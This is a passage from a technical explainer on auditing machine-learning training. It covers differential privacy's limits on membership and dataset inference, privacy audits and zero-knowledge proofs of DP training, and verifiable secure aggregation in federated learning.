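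Zhang and colleagues describe three methods that can provide sound evidence. Data owners can watermark their data before releasing it, or show that the model reproduces long passages word for word. They can also plant a "canary", such as a random nine-digit number in an article. If the trainer never used the article, the number is independent of the model, so the chance that it ranks among the model's top $k$ choices out of $N$ is at most $k/N$. The chance of ranking in the top 1,000 out of a billion is one in a million. But the owner has to plant the canary before the trainer collects the data, so this method cannot help a patient whose record is already in the dataset.

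### The limit that DP puts on every test

DP caps all of these tests, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Let $S$ be the set of all models for which a test answers "yes, the trainer used this record". The probability of a yes when the trainer did not use it is the false positive rate (FPR), and the probability of a yes when the trainer did is the true positive rate (TPR). Putting these into the definition gives the bound that Erlingsson and colleagues state:

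$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1, $\delta$ is negligible and the auditor accepts 1% false positives. The test can then identify at most about 2.7% of the records that the trainer used. If the auditor tests 100 used records and 100 unused ones, at best it can expect about 2.7 correct hits and one false one, so about 73% of hits would be correct. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) gives the matching general limit, $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$, for cases where each record is as likely to be in the data as not. The auditor would learn even less from a negative result, because at least 97% of the used records would also test negative.

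At $\varepsilon = 8$ and a 1% false positive rate, the formula caps the true positive rate at 2,981%, which is no limit. The swapped version of the inequality caps it at 99.97%, which is hardly better. But if a court insisted on a false positive rate of one in a million, the cap at $\varepsilon = 8$ would be about 0.3%. Whether a given $\varepsilon$ blocks an audit therefore depends on how sure the auditor needs to be.

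Differential privacy brings privacy and verification into direct conflict. The guarantee that stops a stranger from learning that Mrs Smith was a patient also stops her from showing, with the model alone, that the hospital used her record without permission. It also protects a trainer who broke the rules, provided the stated $\varepsilon$ is true.

### From one record to a whole dataset

Many audits concern more than one record. A publisher wants to know about its archive, for example, and the bank in the earlier example about its customer file. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, gives the standard rule for groups. If a procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private for one record, then for $k$ records together it is

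$$\left(k\varepsilon, \; k e^{k\varepsilon} \delta\right)\text{-private}$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor in the cap grows from 2.7 for one record to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, for ten. At a 1% false positive rate, the guarantee no longer rules out a test that detects the group every time. The allowance $\delta$ grows too, by a factor of about 220,000, so a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ for one record would exceed 1 for ten and make the guarantee meaningless.

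Dataset inference tests add up the weak signals from many records. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes that a neutral arbiter with extra access to a suspect model use such a test to settle whether its developer trained on a writer's manuscripts. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) notes that the strength of such a test depends on the number of samples.

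A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a membership test has an AUC of only 0.55 and its scores follow a bell curve. The scores of used records are then on average about 0.18 standard deviations higher than those of unused ones. With $n$ independent records, the gap in the average score, measured against the random variation in that average, is

$$z = 0.18 \sqrt{n}$$

For 1,000 records this is about 5.6 standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. But errors add up in the same way, so if the suspect records differ from the comparison records by 0.18 standard deviations for some innocent reason, such as a simpler writing style, the test will produce equally strong evidence against an innocent trainer. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) found that an early version of the method gave false positives for models trained on separate datasets of the same kind. It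 also warns that the method may be unsuitable for healthcare, where the records have to stay private.

An auditor may still be unable to detect a group of records even when DP no longer rules it out. The group rule holds for every procedure that satisfies the definition, including the leakiest, and DP-SGD may leak less. *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (2022) finds that for the variants it studies, privacy loss can grow with the square root of the group's size, so the loss for ten records would be about three times the loss for one. Real tests also detect single records far less often than the limit allows. Against a classifier with an $\varepsilon$ of 10, which is too high for the cap to limit detection, the test that Erlingsson and colleagues ran caught 7.8% of the training records at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 5% for guessing.

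An experiment by Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, shows how large the gap can be for groups. They invented facts about fictional places and trained GPT-2 on them with DP-SGD for 15 passes through the data. Some of the facts appeared 60 times in each pass. At an $\varepsilon$ of 13 or less, the model learned none of them. For 60 records at $\varepsilon = 13$, the group rule would have allowed a factor of $e^{780}$, far more than perfect recall would need. A dataset test might still have detected the training, because a model can retain a faint statistical trace of a fact without being able to recall it.

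### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that was then the largest open model trained with DP from the start. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the model has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. A test with a 1% false positive rate can therefore identify at most about 7.4% of the protected units in the training data.

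Each unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words of English. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. A novel of 100,000 words would fill about 130 sequences, but the group rule gives no guarantee beyond about ten. The software could also draw a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. For a document drawn seven times, the factor is $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the model essentially does not know a fact that appeared in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appeared in many. They add that where data belong to identifiable users, it would be better to treat all of a user's data as one unit.

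The researchers also tested for memorised text by giving VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model they compared had produced some. An accuser would therefore probably have little success extracting long passages from VaultGemma.

This protection cost a lot of quality. The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a model of the same size that Google trained without DP, and with GPT-2 from 2019:

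| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer training methods. But Ramesh and colleagues also compared VaultGemma with a Gemma 2 model that had the same mix of training data and about twice as many weights. When the models wrote articles on scientific topics, about 40% of VaultGemma's factual claims were correct, compared with 50% for Gemma 2. GPT-2 scored 39%, even though the reference articles did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-2.

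DP also requires a lot of computation. The noise does not grow with the batch, so a bigger batch reduces its relative effect, and VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed roughly 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, though it is small by current standards. A developer competing on quality has little reason to accept these drawbacks for its whole training run, so auditors are more likely to encounter DP in models fine-tuned on sensitive data.

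### What remains open to an auditor

If $\varepsilon$ is small, an auditor who has only the finished model cannot show either that the trainer used one particular record or that the trainer didn't. The auditor could in principle tell whether the trainer used a book, an archive or a customer file if it spans many protected units, but no test is guaranteed to work.

An auditor can also still test for facts about the data as a whole, such as what share of the patients were women or whether most of the text came from one country. DP hides the contribution of each record, while these facts describe all the records together. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) concludes that DP does not prevent such tests, and *QuanText* (2026) describes DP's protection against them as weak. This helps an auditor who suspects that a dataset is biased, but it also means that DP does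 not keep the make-up of a company's data secret.

DP limits what the weights reveal, but it does not stop a trainer from showing an auditor its training data. If the hospital gives an auditor access to its training record, the auditor can look up Mrs Smith directly, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. Confidentiality rules and data protection law may prevent this.

The trainer can give an auditor all the checkpoints without weakening the guarantee, because the standard accounting for DP-SGD, including Ganesh's, assumes that an observer sees the weights after every step. The same cap applies to any test the auditor runs on them. Sharing the random seeds would break the guarantee, because anyone who can regenerate the noise can subtract it. If an auditor needs the seeds to repeat the training, the guarantee no longer protects the patients from that auditor, so it has to be someone the hospital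 trusts with their data.

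## How can anyone check that a promised privacy protection was applied?

DP limits what membership tests can reveal only if the stated ε is true. A hospital that announces an ε of 1 may have added too little noise, because of a bug or to keep the model accurate, and its patients could not tell from using the model. An auditor can attack the protection and measure how well the attack works, which may show that the claim is false. To show that the claim is true, the trainer has to prove that it carried out the protective steps, and so far this has been practical only for very small models.

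### Turning guesses into a lower bound

An audit uses DP's cap on membership tests in reverse. The auditor measures how well a test works and calculates the smallest ε that would allow such a result:

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, applied this to a training method called Backpropagation Clipping. Its developers had reported an ε of 0.21, with a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$, for a model that recognised 98.9% of the handwritten digits in a standard test.

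The auditors took one image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in the corner to make it stand out. They then trained 100,000 models on the standard 60,000 images and another 100,000 on the same images plus the altered one. Their test flagged a model as trained on the altered image if the model's loss on that image was below a fixed threshold. It flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. If ε had been 0.21, the expected number of true positives, given 174 false positives, would have been at most about 216.

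Putting the measured rates into the formula gives

$$\ln \frac{0.04922 - 0.00001}{0.00174} \approx 3.3$$

Some of this could be luck, so the auditors replaced the measured rates with cautious limits of at least 4,491 true positives and at most 274 false positives. These limits still gave an ε above 2.79, more than ten times the stated value, with less than a one in ten billion chance of error.

The cause was a coding mistake that made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the code. Refuting the claim with 99% confidence would have taken only 1,000 models and about eight hours on one graphics processor. The models were tiny, though, and nobody could train a large language model 1,000 times for an audit.

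### Why passing an audit proves little

Even if the test had failed to detect the altered image, the auditors would not have confirmed the stated ε, because the guarantee covers every possible record and every possible test, and they had tried only one of each. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit that measured an ε of 1.6 where the mathematical analysis gave an upper limit of 8. The real leakage could be anywhere between the two, because the analysis may overestimate it or the test may underestimate it.

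Better tests would narrow such gaps for honest trainers, but they cannot rule out dishonesty. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that a training program with no differential privacy guarantee can pass every audit that examines only its outputs. A regulator could therefore reasonably act against a company whose model fails an audit, but should not treat a pass as proof that the promised protection was applied.

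### Auditing with one training run, or none

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) introduced an audit that doesn't require training thousands of models. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. After a single training run, the auditor scores each canary, for example by how much training lowered the model's loss on it. They then guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and may decline to guess about the rest.

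If $\delta$ is negligible, DP again limits the chance that any one guess is right to $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$. If a trainer states an ε of 1 and the auditor makes 1,000 guesses, at most about 731 should be right on average. If 900 are right, the formula gives an ε of about 2.2, or at least 1.8 with 95% confidence, so the stated value is false.

Steinke and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. They measured an ε of at least 1.8, against a proved limit of 4, but the auditor had to see the weights after every step. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) came close to the proved limit with two training runs and exposed bugs that earlier audits had missed, but it also assumed that the auditor saw every update. A trainer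 that keeps its checkpoints secret will therefore get a weaker audit.

Even the best auditor cannot eliminate some of the gap in one-run audits. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) illustrates this with programs that have no finite ε but appear almost harmless in a one-run audit. One such program publishes its entire dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, even the best auditor can expect only 50.5% correct guesses. Another program publishes one randomly chosen record in full, which destroys that person's privacy but gives the auditor no information about the other canaries.

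The most serious obstacle for DP-SGD is interference between canaries. DP protects a record even against someone who knows all the others, but a one-run auditor does not know which other canaries are in the data. Each training step adds many gradients together, so the effects of individual canaries are hard to separate. Keinan and colleagues propose ways to reduce this interference, including a version in which the auditor adapts during the audit. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes another variant, in which the auditor guesses which canary the trainer used from each of several sets. The variant's developers found that it gave better estimates.

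All these methods need the trainer to cooperate before training starts. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) instead estimates the leakage of a model that has already been released, by comparing records known to be in its training data with records known to be outside it. The records were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may differ in ways unrelated to training, and the method includes corrections for this. The estimate depends heavily on these corrections, because mismatches between the two groups of texts can strongly distort a membership test.

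### Looking for mistakes in the code

An auditor who can read the software can check it for mistakes directly instead of inferring them from finished models. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs a DP program twice on small datasets that differ in one record. The tool records the output of every step that adds noise in the first run, then forces those steps to produce the same outputs in the second. The rest of the program is supposed to depend on the data only through these noisy outputs, so it should behave identically in both runs, and any difference is a leak. The tool also measures how much the extra record changed the input to each noisy step. If the change exceeds the limit that the programmer declared, the noise is too small.

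The researchers tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. One program spent its privacy budget twice on the same column but counted it once, so the true ε could be double the reported value. Another added no noise at all under certain settings. Opacus, a library for DP training, used the exact number of training records in a calculation that should not have depended on it. This matters mainly for small datasets. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier. The researchers stopped at the first bug they found in each implementation, so there may be more.

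These were mostly honest errors in software that anyone could inspect, which suggests that a company's private code deserves at least as much suspicion. But a code review covers only the code the auditor receives, so the hospital could submit a correct program and train its model with a different one.

### Noise that neither side can choose

Even if the auditor knows which program ran, the random numbers are hard to check. DP-SGD draws the noise for each weight from a bell curve, which can produce any value. Suppose the standard deviation should be 4 and the trainer added only 0.3. Properly drawn noise would be that close to zero about 6% of the time, so the small value doesn't prove that the trainer cheated.

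With millions of weights, an auditor could check whether the noise had the right spread overall, but showing the auditor the noise would expose the patients. The check would also miss a subtler form of cheating that Shamsabadi and colleagues describe, in which a trainer repeats the training with different random seeds and keeps the most accurate model. The noise in that model would look normal, but the guarantee assumes that nobody selects the noise. Letting the auditor pick the seed would prevent this, but would also expose the patients.

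Researchers first worked on this problem for statistics and database queries. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes VerDP, a system that checks that a query is differentially private and then proves that the answer was calculated correctly, without revealing the data. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Biswas and Cormode later combined public and private randomness so that outsiders could audit the noise.

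Confidential-DPproof, the system that Shamsabadi and colleagues built, applies the idea to training. The trainer and auditor create the seed together:

1. The trainer commits to its training data, and the two sides agree on the program and its settings.
2. The trainer picks a random number $k$ and sends the auditor a commitment to it.
3. The auditor picks a random number $r$ and sends it to the trainer.
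4. The trainer combines them into the seed $s = k \oplus r$. The symbol $\oplus$ means comparing the numbers bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

The trainer cannot control the seed $s$, because it committed to $k$ before it saw $r$. The auditor does not know $k$, so it cannot work out the seed or the noise. The trainer's software derives all the random choices in the training run from $s$.

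### Proving that the noise was added

The trainer then produces a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the agreed program. The proof covers the choice of each batch, the gradient of each record, the clipping, the noise, the update to the weights and the number of steps. The auditor learns that the trainer did all this correctly, but does not see the data, the weights or the seed.

Noise is awkward to prove because computers usually generate evenly distributed random numbers and then convert them to a bell curve. Confidential-DPproof does this with a standard formula that turns two such numbers, $u_1$ and $u_2$, into one noise value:

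$$z = \sqrt{-2 \ln u_1} \, \cos(2\pi u_2)$$

Cryptographic proofs are built mainly from additions and multiplications, but this proof also has to cover the logarithm, square root and cosine for every noise value. VeriDP, a newer system, uses approximations and a lookup table instead. Abdolmaleki and colleagues calculate that the resulting small errors in the noise slightly increase $\delta$ and leave $\varepsilon$ unchanged.

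Shamsabadi and colleagues tested their system on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits, with $\delta$ set to $10^{-5}$:

| Dataset | Running time | Accuracy | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 hours | 80% | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 hours | 88% | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 100 hours | 91% | 0.55 |
| Handwritten digits | about 100 hours | 98% | 0.74 |

More training steps improve accuracy but use up more of the privacy budget, so ε rises with running time. The longest CIFAR-10 run had 225 steps of about 27 minutes each.

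*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also puts the time needed to produce such certificates at around 100 hours, even on CIFAR-10. A full neural network would take far longer. Shamsabadi and colleagues first converted the pictures into lists of numbers with a network trained on public images, then applied DP-SGD and the proof only to a simple classifier with one layer of weights that worked from those lists. Bellet, one of the system's designers, says in the talk *Auditing Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) that the approach is practical for models with up to about 10,000 weights. A hospital could use it for a simple classifier built on a public model, but not to fine-tune all the weights of a language model.

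VeriDP extends such proofs to deeper networks. It proves each training step separately, then combines the proofs into a single proof of about 4 kilobytes. Checking that proof takes a few milliseconds, however long the training was. The largest model tested had 11 million weights. On a single processor core, proving 20 batches of CIFAR-10 training took 86 minutes, or about eight seconds per image. At that rate, proving one pass through the 50,000 training images would take nearly five days, and training usually needs many passes.

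VeriDP also needs no auditor during training, because it calculates the seed from the trainer's own commitment, and anyone can check the proof later. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say the trainer still cannot bias the seed, but they also say that Confidential-DPproof would lose its guarantee about the quality of the randomness if a fixed calculation replaced its auditor. If the trainer has a strong motive to cheat, a random number from the auditor seems safer.

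### What a valid certificate can still get wrong

A proof of this kind starts from the data the trainer committed to. If the hospital had copied details from Mrs Smith's record into other patients' records before committing, the proof would still be valid, but the certified ε would understate how much the model could reveal about her. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest extending the proof to rule out such manipulation.

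Both systems also leave unchecked whether the agreed steps and settings yield the stated ε. Shamsabadi and colleagues rely on a separate public calculation for this. It assumes that the software draws each batch independently at random, but in their experiments the software shuffled the data and divided it into batches. They say that switching to independent draws would add almost no overhead. Abdolmaleki and colleagues likewise list privacy accounting among the things that VeriDP does not certify.

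Cebere and colleagues point out that a zero-knowledge proof shows that the trainer ran the intended algorithm, but not that the algorithm provides the claimed privacy. For example, the developers of Backpropagation Clipping could have correctly proved that they ran their own code, and the certificate would still have stated an ε of 0.21 when the true value was above 2.79. An auditor who relies on such a certificate therefore still needs to test the agreed program for bugs, preferably before training begins.

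## What can be audited when secure aggregation hides each participant's contribution?

The checks described so far assume that a single trainer holds all the data. Hospitals, banks or phone users can also train a model together without pooling their data. Secure aggregation, the usual protection for them, hides each participant's contribution even from the server that runs the training, so the server cannot tell who sent a faulty or dishonest one. Cryptographic proofs can partly restore the server's ability to check contributions when the model is small. Google has moved its own system to protected hardware, where outsiders can check which programs may process the data.

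### Federated learning

In federated learning, a central server coordinates the training and the data stay with the participants. Each round has three steps:

1. The server selects some of the participants and sends them the current weights.
2. Each one trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, which is the change in the weights.
3. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the weights and starts the next round.

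Google has used this method to predict the next word on Android phones, and Apple has used it to adapt Siri's speech recognition, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals have trained models on medical records this way, and banks have trained them on payment data to detect fraud.

An update contains less information than the data behind it, but researchers have reconstructed training data from individual updates. The server's operator can promise not to look at them. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), which describes the training of Google's keyboard app, states that the service averages updates immediately and neither logs the individual ones nor gives anyone access to them. Users could not check this. Secure aggregation makes the promise unnecessary, because the server receives only the sum of the updates.

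### Masks that cancel out

Google researchers led by Keith Bonawitz published the standard secure aggregation protocol in 2017, after a shorter version, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016). Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out when the server sums the updates.

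Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 7 and 9. A and B share the mask 12, A and C share −4, and B and C share 30.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 12 − 4 | 13 |
| B | 7 | − 12 + 30 | 25 |
| C | 9 | + 4 − 30 | −17 |
| Sum | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The server learns that the updates add up to 21 and nothing else about them. A real update has one number for each weight, and each number gets its own masks. The arithmetic wraps around at a large fixed value, like hours on a clock, so a masked number is equally likely to be any value in the range and reveals nothing about the original.

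Phones often lose their connection partway through. If C drops out after agreeing on its masks, the server has 13 and 25, which add up to 38 instead of 12 because the masks they share with C (−4 and 30) do not cancel. To prepare for this, each participant splits the secret seeds that generate its masks into shares and gives one share to each of the others. Any group above a set size, typically more than half the participants, can rebuild the seeds by combining shares, but a smaller group learns nothing about them. The server collects enough shares to rebuild C's masks and subtracts 26 from 38 to get 12.

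This creates a new risk. If C was only slow and its message of −17 arrives later, the server can remove the masks it has just rebuilt and read C's update, 9. Each participant therefore adds a second, private mask and splits that mask's seed among the others too. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains that the others help the server rebuild the pairwise masks of a participant who dropped out, or remove the private mask of one who stayed. They must never do both for the same participant, so the protocol includes a round in which they check that the server has sent everyone the same list of dropouts.

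The full protocol takes five rounds of messages. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that the need for phones to stay online throughout has limited its use.

### What the server can no longer check

Suppose hospital C sends 9,000 instead of 9, by mistake or on purpose. The sum becomes 9,012, and the server can see that something is wrong but not which hospital caused it. A later auditor has the same problem, because the stored messages look random to anyone without the masks.

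A participant can also spoil the result by using masks that don't match its partners'. The original protocol guarantees that updates stay private but not that the sum is correct, which its designers acknowledged is much harder to achieve.

The hardest case for an auditor is a hospital that trains on records it had no right to use, since its update may look ordinary. Without masks, an auditor could ask each hospital to repeat its training step and compare the result with the update on file, but masking leaves the server with no individual updates to compare. A membership test on the finished model might suggest that somebody used a particular patient's record, but it would not show which hospital did.

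### Proving that an update stays within bounds

One remedy is to make each participant prove that its hidden update is not too large. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, replace the masked numbers with commitments that can be combined. A commitment to the value $w$ with the random mask $r$ has the form $g^{w}h^{r}$, where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to work backwards to the exponents. Multiplying the three hospitals' commitments gives

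$$g^{5}h^{r_A} \cdot g^{7}h^{r_B} \cdot g^{9}h^{r_C} = g^{21}h^{r_A + r_B + r_C}$$

The server obtains the sum of the masks in the usual way and removes it, which leaves $g^{21}$. It can recover 21 from this because the sum is fairly small. Another part of each commitment lets the server check that the masks add up to the total it was given, so it can detect a spoiled sum.

Each participant also sends a zero-knowledge proof that every number in its update lies within a set range, or that the update's length (its norm) does not exceed a set limit. DP-SGD imposes the second kind of limit by clipping. If hospital C sends 9,000 when the limit is 20, it cannot produce a valid proof, so the server discards the update and knows that C sent it.

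For an update with 8,192 numbers, producing the proof took 5.5 seconds and checking it took 0.57 seconds on a cloud computer with 16 virtual processors. The commitments and proof took up about 1.5 megabytes, versus 32 kilobytes for the same update as ordinary 32-bit numbers. If computing time and data size grew in proportion to the size of the update, each participant training a model with 10 million weights would need almost two hours of computing and nearly 2 gigabytes of uploads in every round, which would be possible for a hospital but not for a phone.

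The server can reduce the work by checking only a random sample of the numbers, which it picks after the participants commit to their updates. If 1% of the numbers in an update break the limit, a check of 500 will miss all of them less than 1% of the time. Sampling works for limits on individual numbers but not for a limit on an update's total length, because a single enormous number outside the sample could corrupt the calculation. The server can also check one round's proofs while the participants train for the next. The largest model in the RoFL experiments had 818,000 weights.

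*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) offers similar checks with far less data to send. It can also limit how many numbers in an update are nonzero. Each participant needs under 80 seconds of computing for an update of 250,000 16-bit numbers, and the protocol adds only about a tenth to the communication that secure aggregation needs without such checks.

The protection these systems give participants against a server that breaks the rules is less certain. *Armadillo* (2025), which presents a newer protocol of the same kind, points out that the claims of privacy against such a server for RoFL and one version of ACORN have no formal proof, and that the standard proof method would not work for either system as designed. Nobody has shown that they leak, but participants who distrust the server have less assurance than the claims suggest.

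### What a bound does not catch

A bound on the size of each update limits how far one participant can push the model in one round. In the RoFL experiments, this stopped a single participant from planting false behaviour in the model with one oversized update. But a participant who took part in many rounds could still teach the model wrong answers about rare kinds of input while staying within the bound. The researchers see no way for a bound to prevent this without also stopping the model from learning about rare cases, because honest updates about unusual data look much like malicious ones.

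They consider this a minor concern for phones, since the server picks participants at random from a huge pool, and an attacker would need to control more than 1% of the phones to be selected regularly. That reasoning does not apply to a group of ten hospitals that all take part in every round, because a single careless or dishonest member gets another chance each round.

A proof that an update is within a size bound also doesn't show what data produced it. A hospital that trained on uncleared records, mislabelled scans or invented patients would pass as easily as one that followed the rules. Most of the claims an auditor wants to check are about the training data.

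### Committing during training and auditing later

Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, go further with Arc, a system that lets an auditor ask questions about the hidden data long after training. Arc works with secure multi-party computation, in which a few computers train a model together on data that none of them can see. Each number is split into random pieces that add up to it, one per computer, so a 9 might become 4, 25 and −20. The computers can add two such numbers by each adding its own pieces, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them.

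Before training, each data owner publishes a commitment to its dataset, and the computers that will train the model check that the pieces of data they received match it. They then train the model, commit to the result and sign a receipt that links the model to the datasets. If someone later questions one of the model's decisions, the owners submit their data again, in pieces. The system compares the data with the receipt and identifies any owner whose data have changed. If everything matches, the computers calculate the answer to the auditor's question, such as which hospital's data contributed most to a wrong diagnosis, and reveal nothing else. The system rejects any question not on an approved list, because answers can also reveal private information.

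Comparing the data with a commitment would normally mean recomputing a hash inside the multi-party computation, which is very slow. Arc instead treats the dataset as the coefficients of a polynomial. For the data 5, 7 and 9, this is

$$g(z) = 5z + 7z^2 + 9z^3$$

The computers pick a random value for $z$ and calculate $g(z)$ from their pieces, and the owner proves that the committed polynomial gives the same result. At $z = 2$ the result is 110, but if the owner had changed the 9 to an 8, it would be 102. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, and Arc chooses $z$ from such a large range that $z$ will almost never be one of them. A random number added to the result keeps it from revealing anything about the data.

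The table shows the cost of training with three computers on a fast local network:

| Model | Private training | Added by Arc | Added if hashes are used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income classifier, 3,000 weights | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Handwritten digits, 431,000 weights | 2 hours | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| CIFAR-10 images, 3.9 million weights | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours |
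| BERT language model, 85 million weights | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days |

The training receipt is 496 bytes, whatever the size of the dataset. Arc itself therefore adds little overhead, and the private training uses most of the resources. The researchers extrapolated the 5.4 days for BERT from a shorter run, and that figure covers a single pass through only 2,500 examples. These figures also assume that the three computers follow the protocol, though they may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Protecting against computers that cheat adds more overhead, and for BERT over a long-distance network the researchers considered it beyond the current state of the art.

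Multi-party computation becomes much slower as more computers join, so Arc suits a few banks or hospitals better than millions of phones. Arc also needs the original data at the time of the audit. If a hospital had erased a patient's record at the patient's request, it could no longer supply the dataset it had committed to, and Arc would flag the hospital as the party at fault.

### When the sum itself gives something away

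Even when individual updates are hidden, their sum can reveal private information. Hospitals A and B know their own updates, 5 and 7, so together they can subtract them from the sum, 21, and learn that C's was 9. This is harder with thousands of participants, but Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) warn in *Confidential Federated Computations* that secure aggregation does not stop a dishonest operator from filling a round with fake participants to expose a real one. Even if the operator is honest, the sum can carry traces of one person's unusual data into the model.

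Trainers therefore often add differential privacy, with noise added either on the phones or on the server. If each phone adds enough to protect itself from the server, the total noise is far more than the result needs. If the server adds it once to the sum, the result is more accurate, but users have to trust the server to do so. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google searches for new words that people type on its keyboard. With noise added on the phones, each search took weeks, and the guarantee against a server that looked at individual uploads was only an $\varepsilon$ of 10 per phone per day. When Google moved the noise to servers whose software outsiders can check, $\varepsilon$ fell to about 1.1 per phone per week, and the system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

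### Letting outsiders check the server's code

Google calls this newer approach confidential federated computation. It relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), another name for secure enclaves like the one in OpenMined's trials. In the version that Daly and colleagues use to train models, the process works as follows:

1. Google publishes the training program and the software that runs it, and records signed fingerprints of both in a public log run by an independent nonprofit. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can delete an entry without being noticed.
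2. A phone receives an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in a TEE, together with a policy that names the only programs allowed to process the data.
3. The phone checks that the key service's software and the policy are both in the log. It then encrypts its data, attaches the policy and uploads them.
4. The key service releases the decryption key only to a TEE whose attestation shows that it is running a program named in the policy.
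5. That program trains the model with differential privacy and releases only the protected result.

The key service also records what each program has released. Without this record, an operator could repeat the same training with fresh noise each time and average the results to cancel out the noise.

In the old system, a determined user could inspect the software on the phone but couldn't tell what happened on the server. Now someone who has never taken part can read the log and list every program that could have processed anyone's data. The phones still check only that a program is in the log, so the protection depends on someone reading the code and noticing if it adds too little noise. Cebere and colleagues found bugs in open-source libraries, so publication alone doesn't ensure that someone will notice such problems.

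Google already trains keyboard models this way. For a Japanese model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them, while the old one had reached 8.5 million phones in 38 days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, it worked as well as its predecessor with a third of the privacy loss, which fell from 0.641 to 0.215 on a scale called zCDP. By the standard conversion to $\varepsilon$, with a $\delta$ of $10^{-10}$, the loss fell by less than half, from about 8.3 to 4.7. So far, the models have had at most 10 million weights. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger ones may need graphics processors inside the protected environment.

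The phones now upload their training data in encrypted form instead of sending only updates. This lets the server do the heavy computing and makes hidden updates easier to police, because a program inside the TEE can clip each one without needing a cryptographic proof from the phone. But more is exposed if the hardware protection fails. Eichner and colleagues exclude from the threats their design covers both physical attacks on the chips and side channels, which are indirect clues such as the timing of a computation. They argue that users lose their privacy only if the hardware fails *and* someone inside the operation exploits the failure. This offers some reassurance about outside thieves, but less when the company running the servers is itself under suspicion.

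For simpler statistics, Google has built a system that runs secure aggregation inside a TEE. As Gascón and Raykova describe it, each person's data stay encrypted there even if the chip has a flaw. Each phone sends a single message, and small committees of phones help decrypt the total. Gascón and Raykova expect people to keep finding new side-channel flaws, so they don't want privacy to depend on the hardware alone. The system computes sums, for example to measure how well Android's safety warnings work, and does not yet train models.

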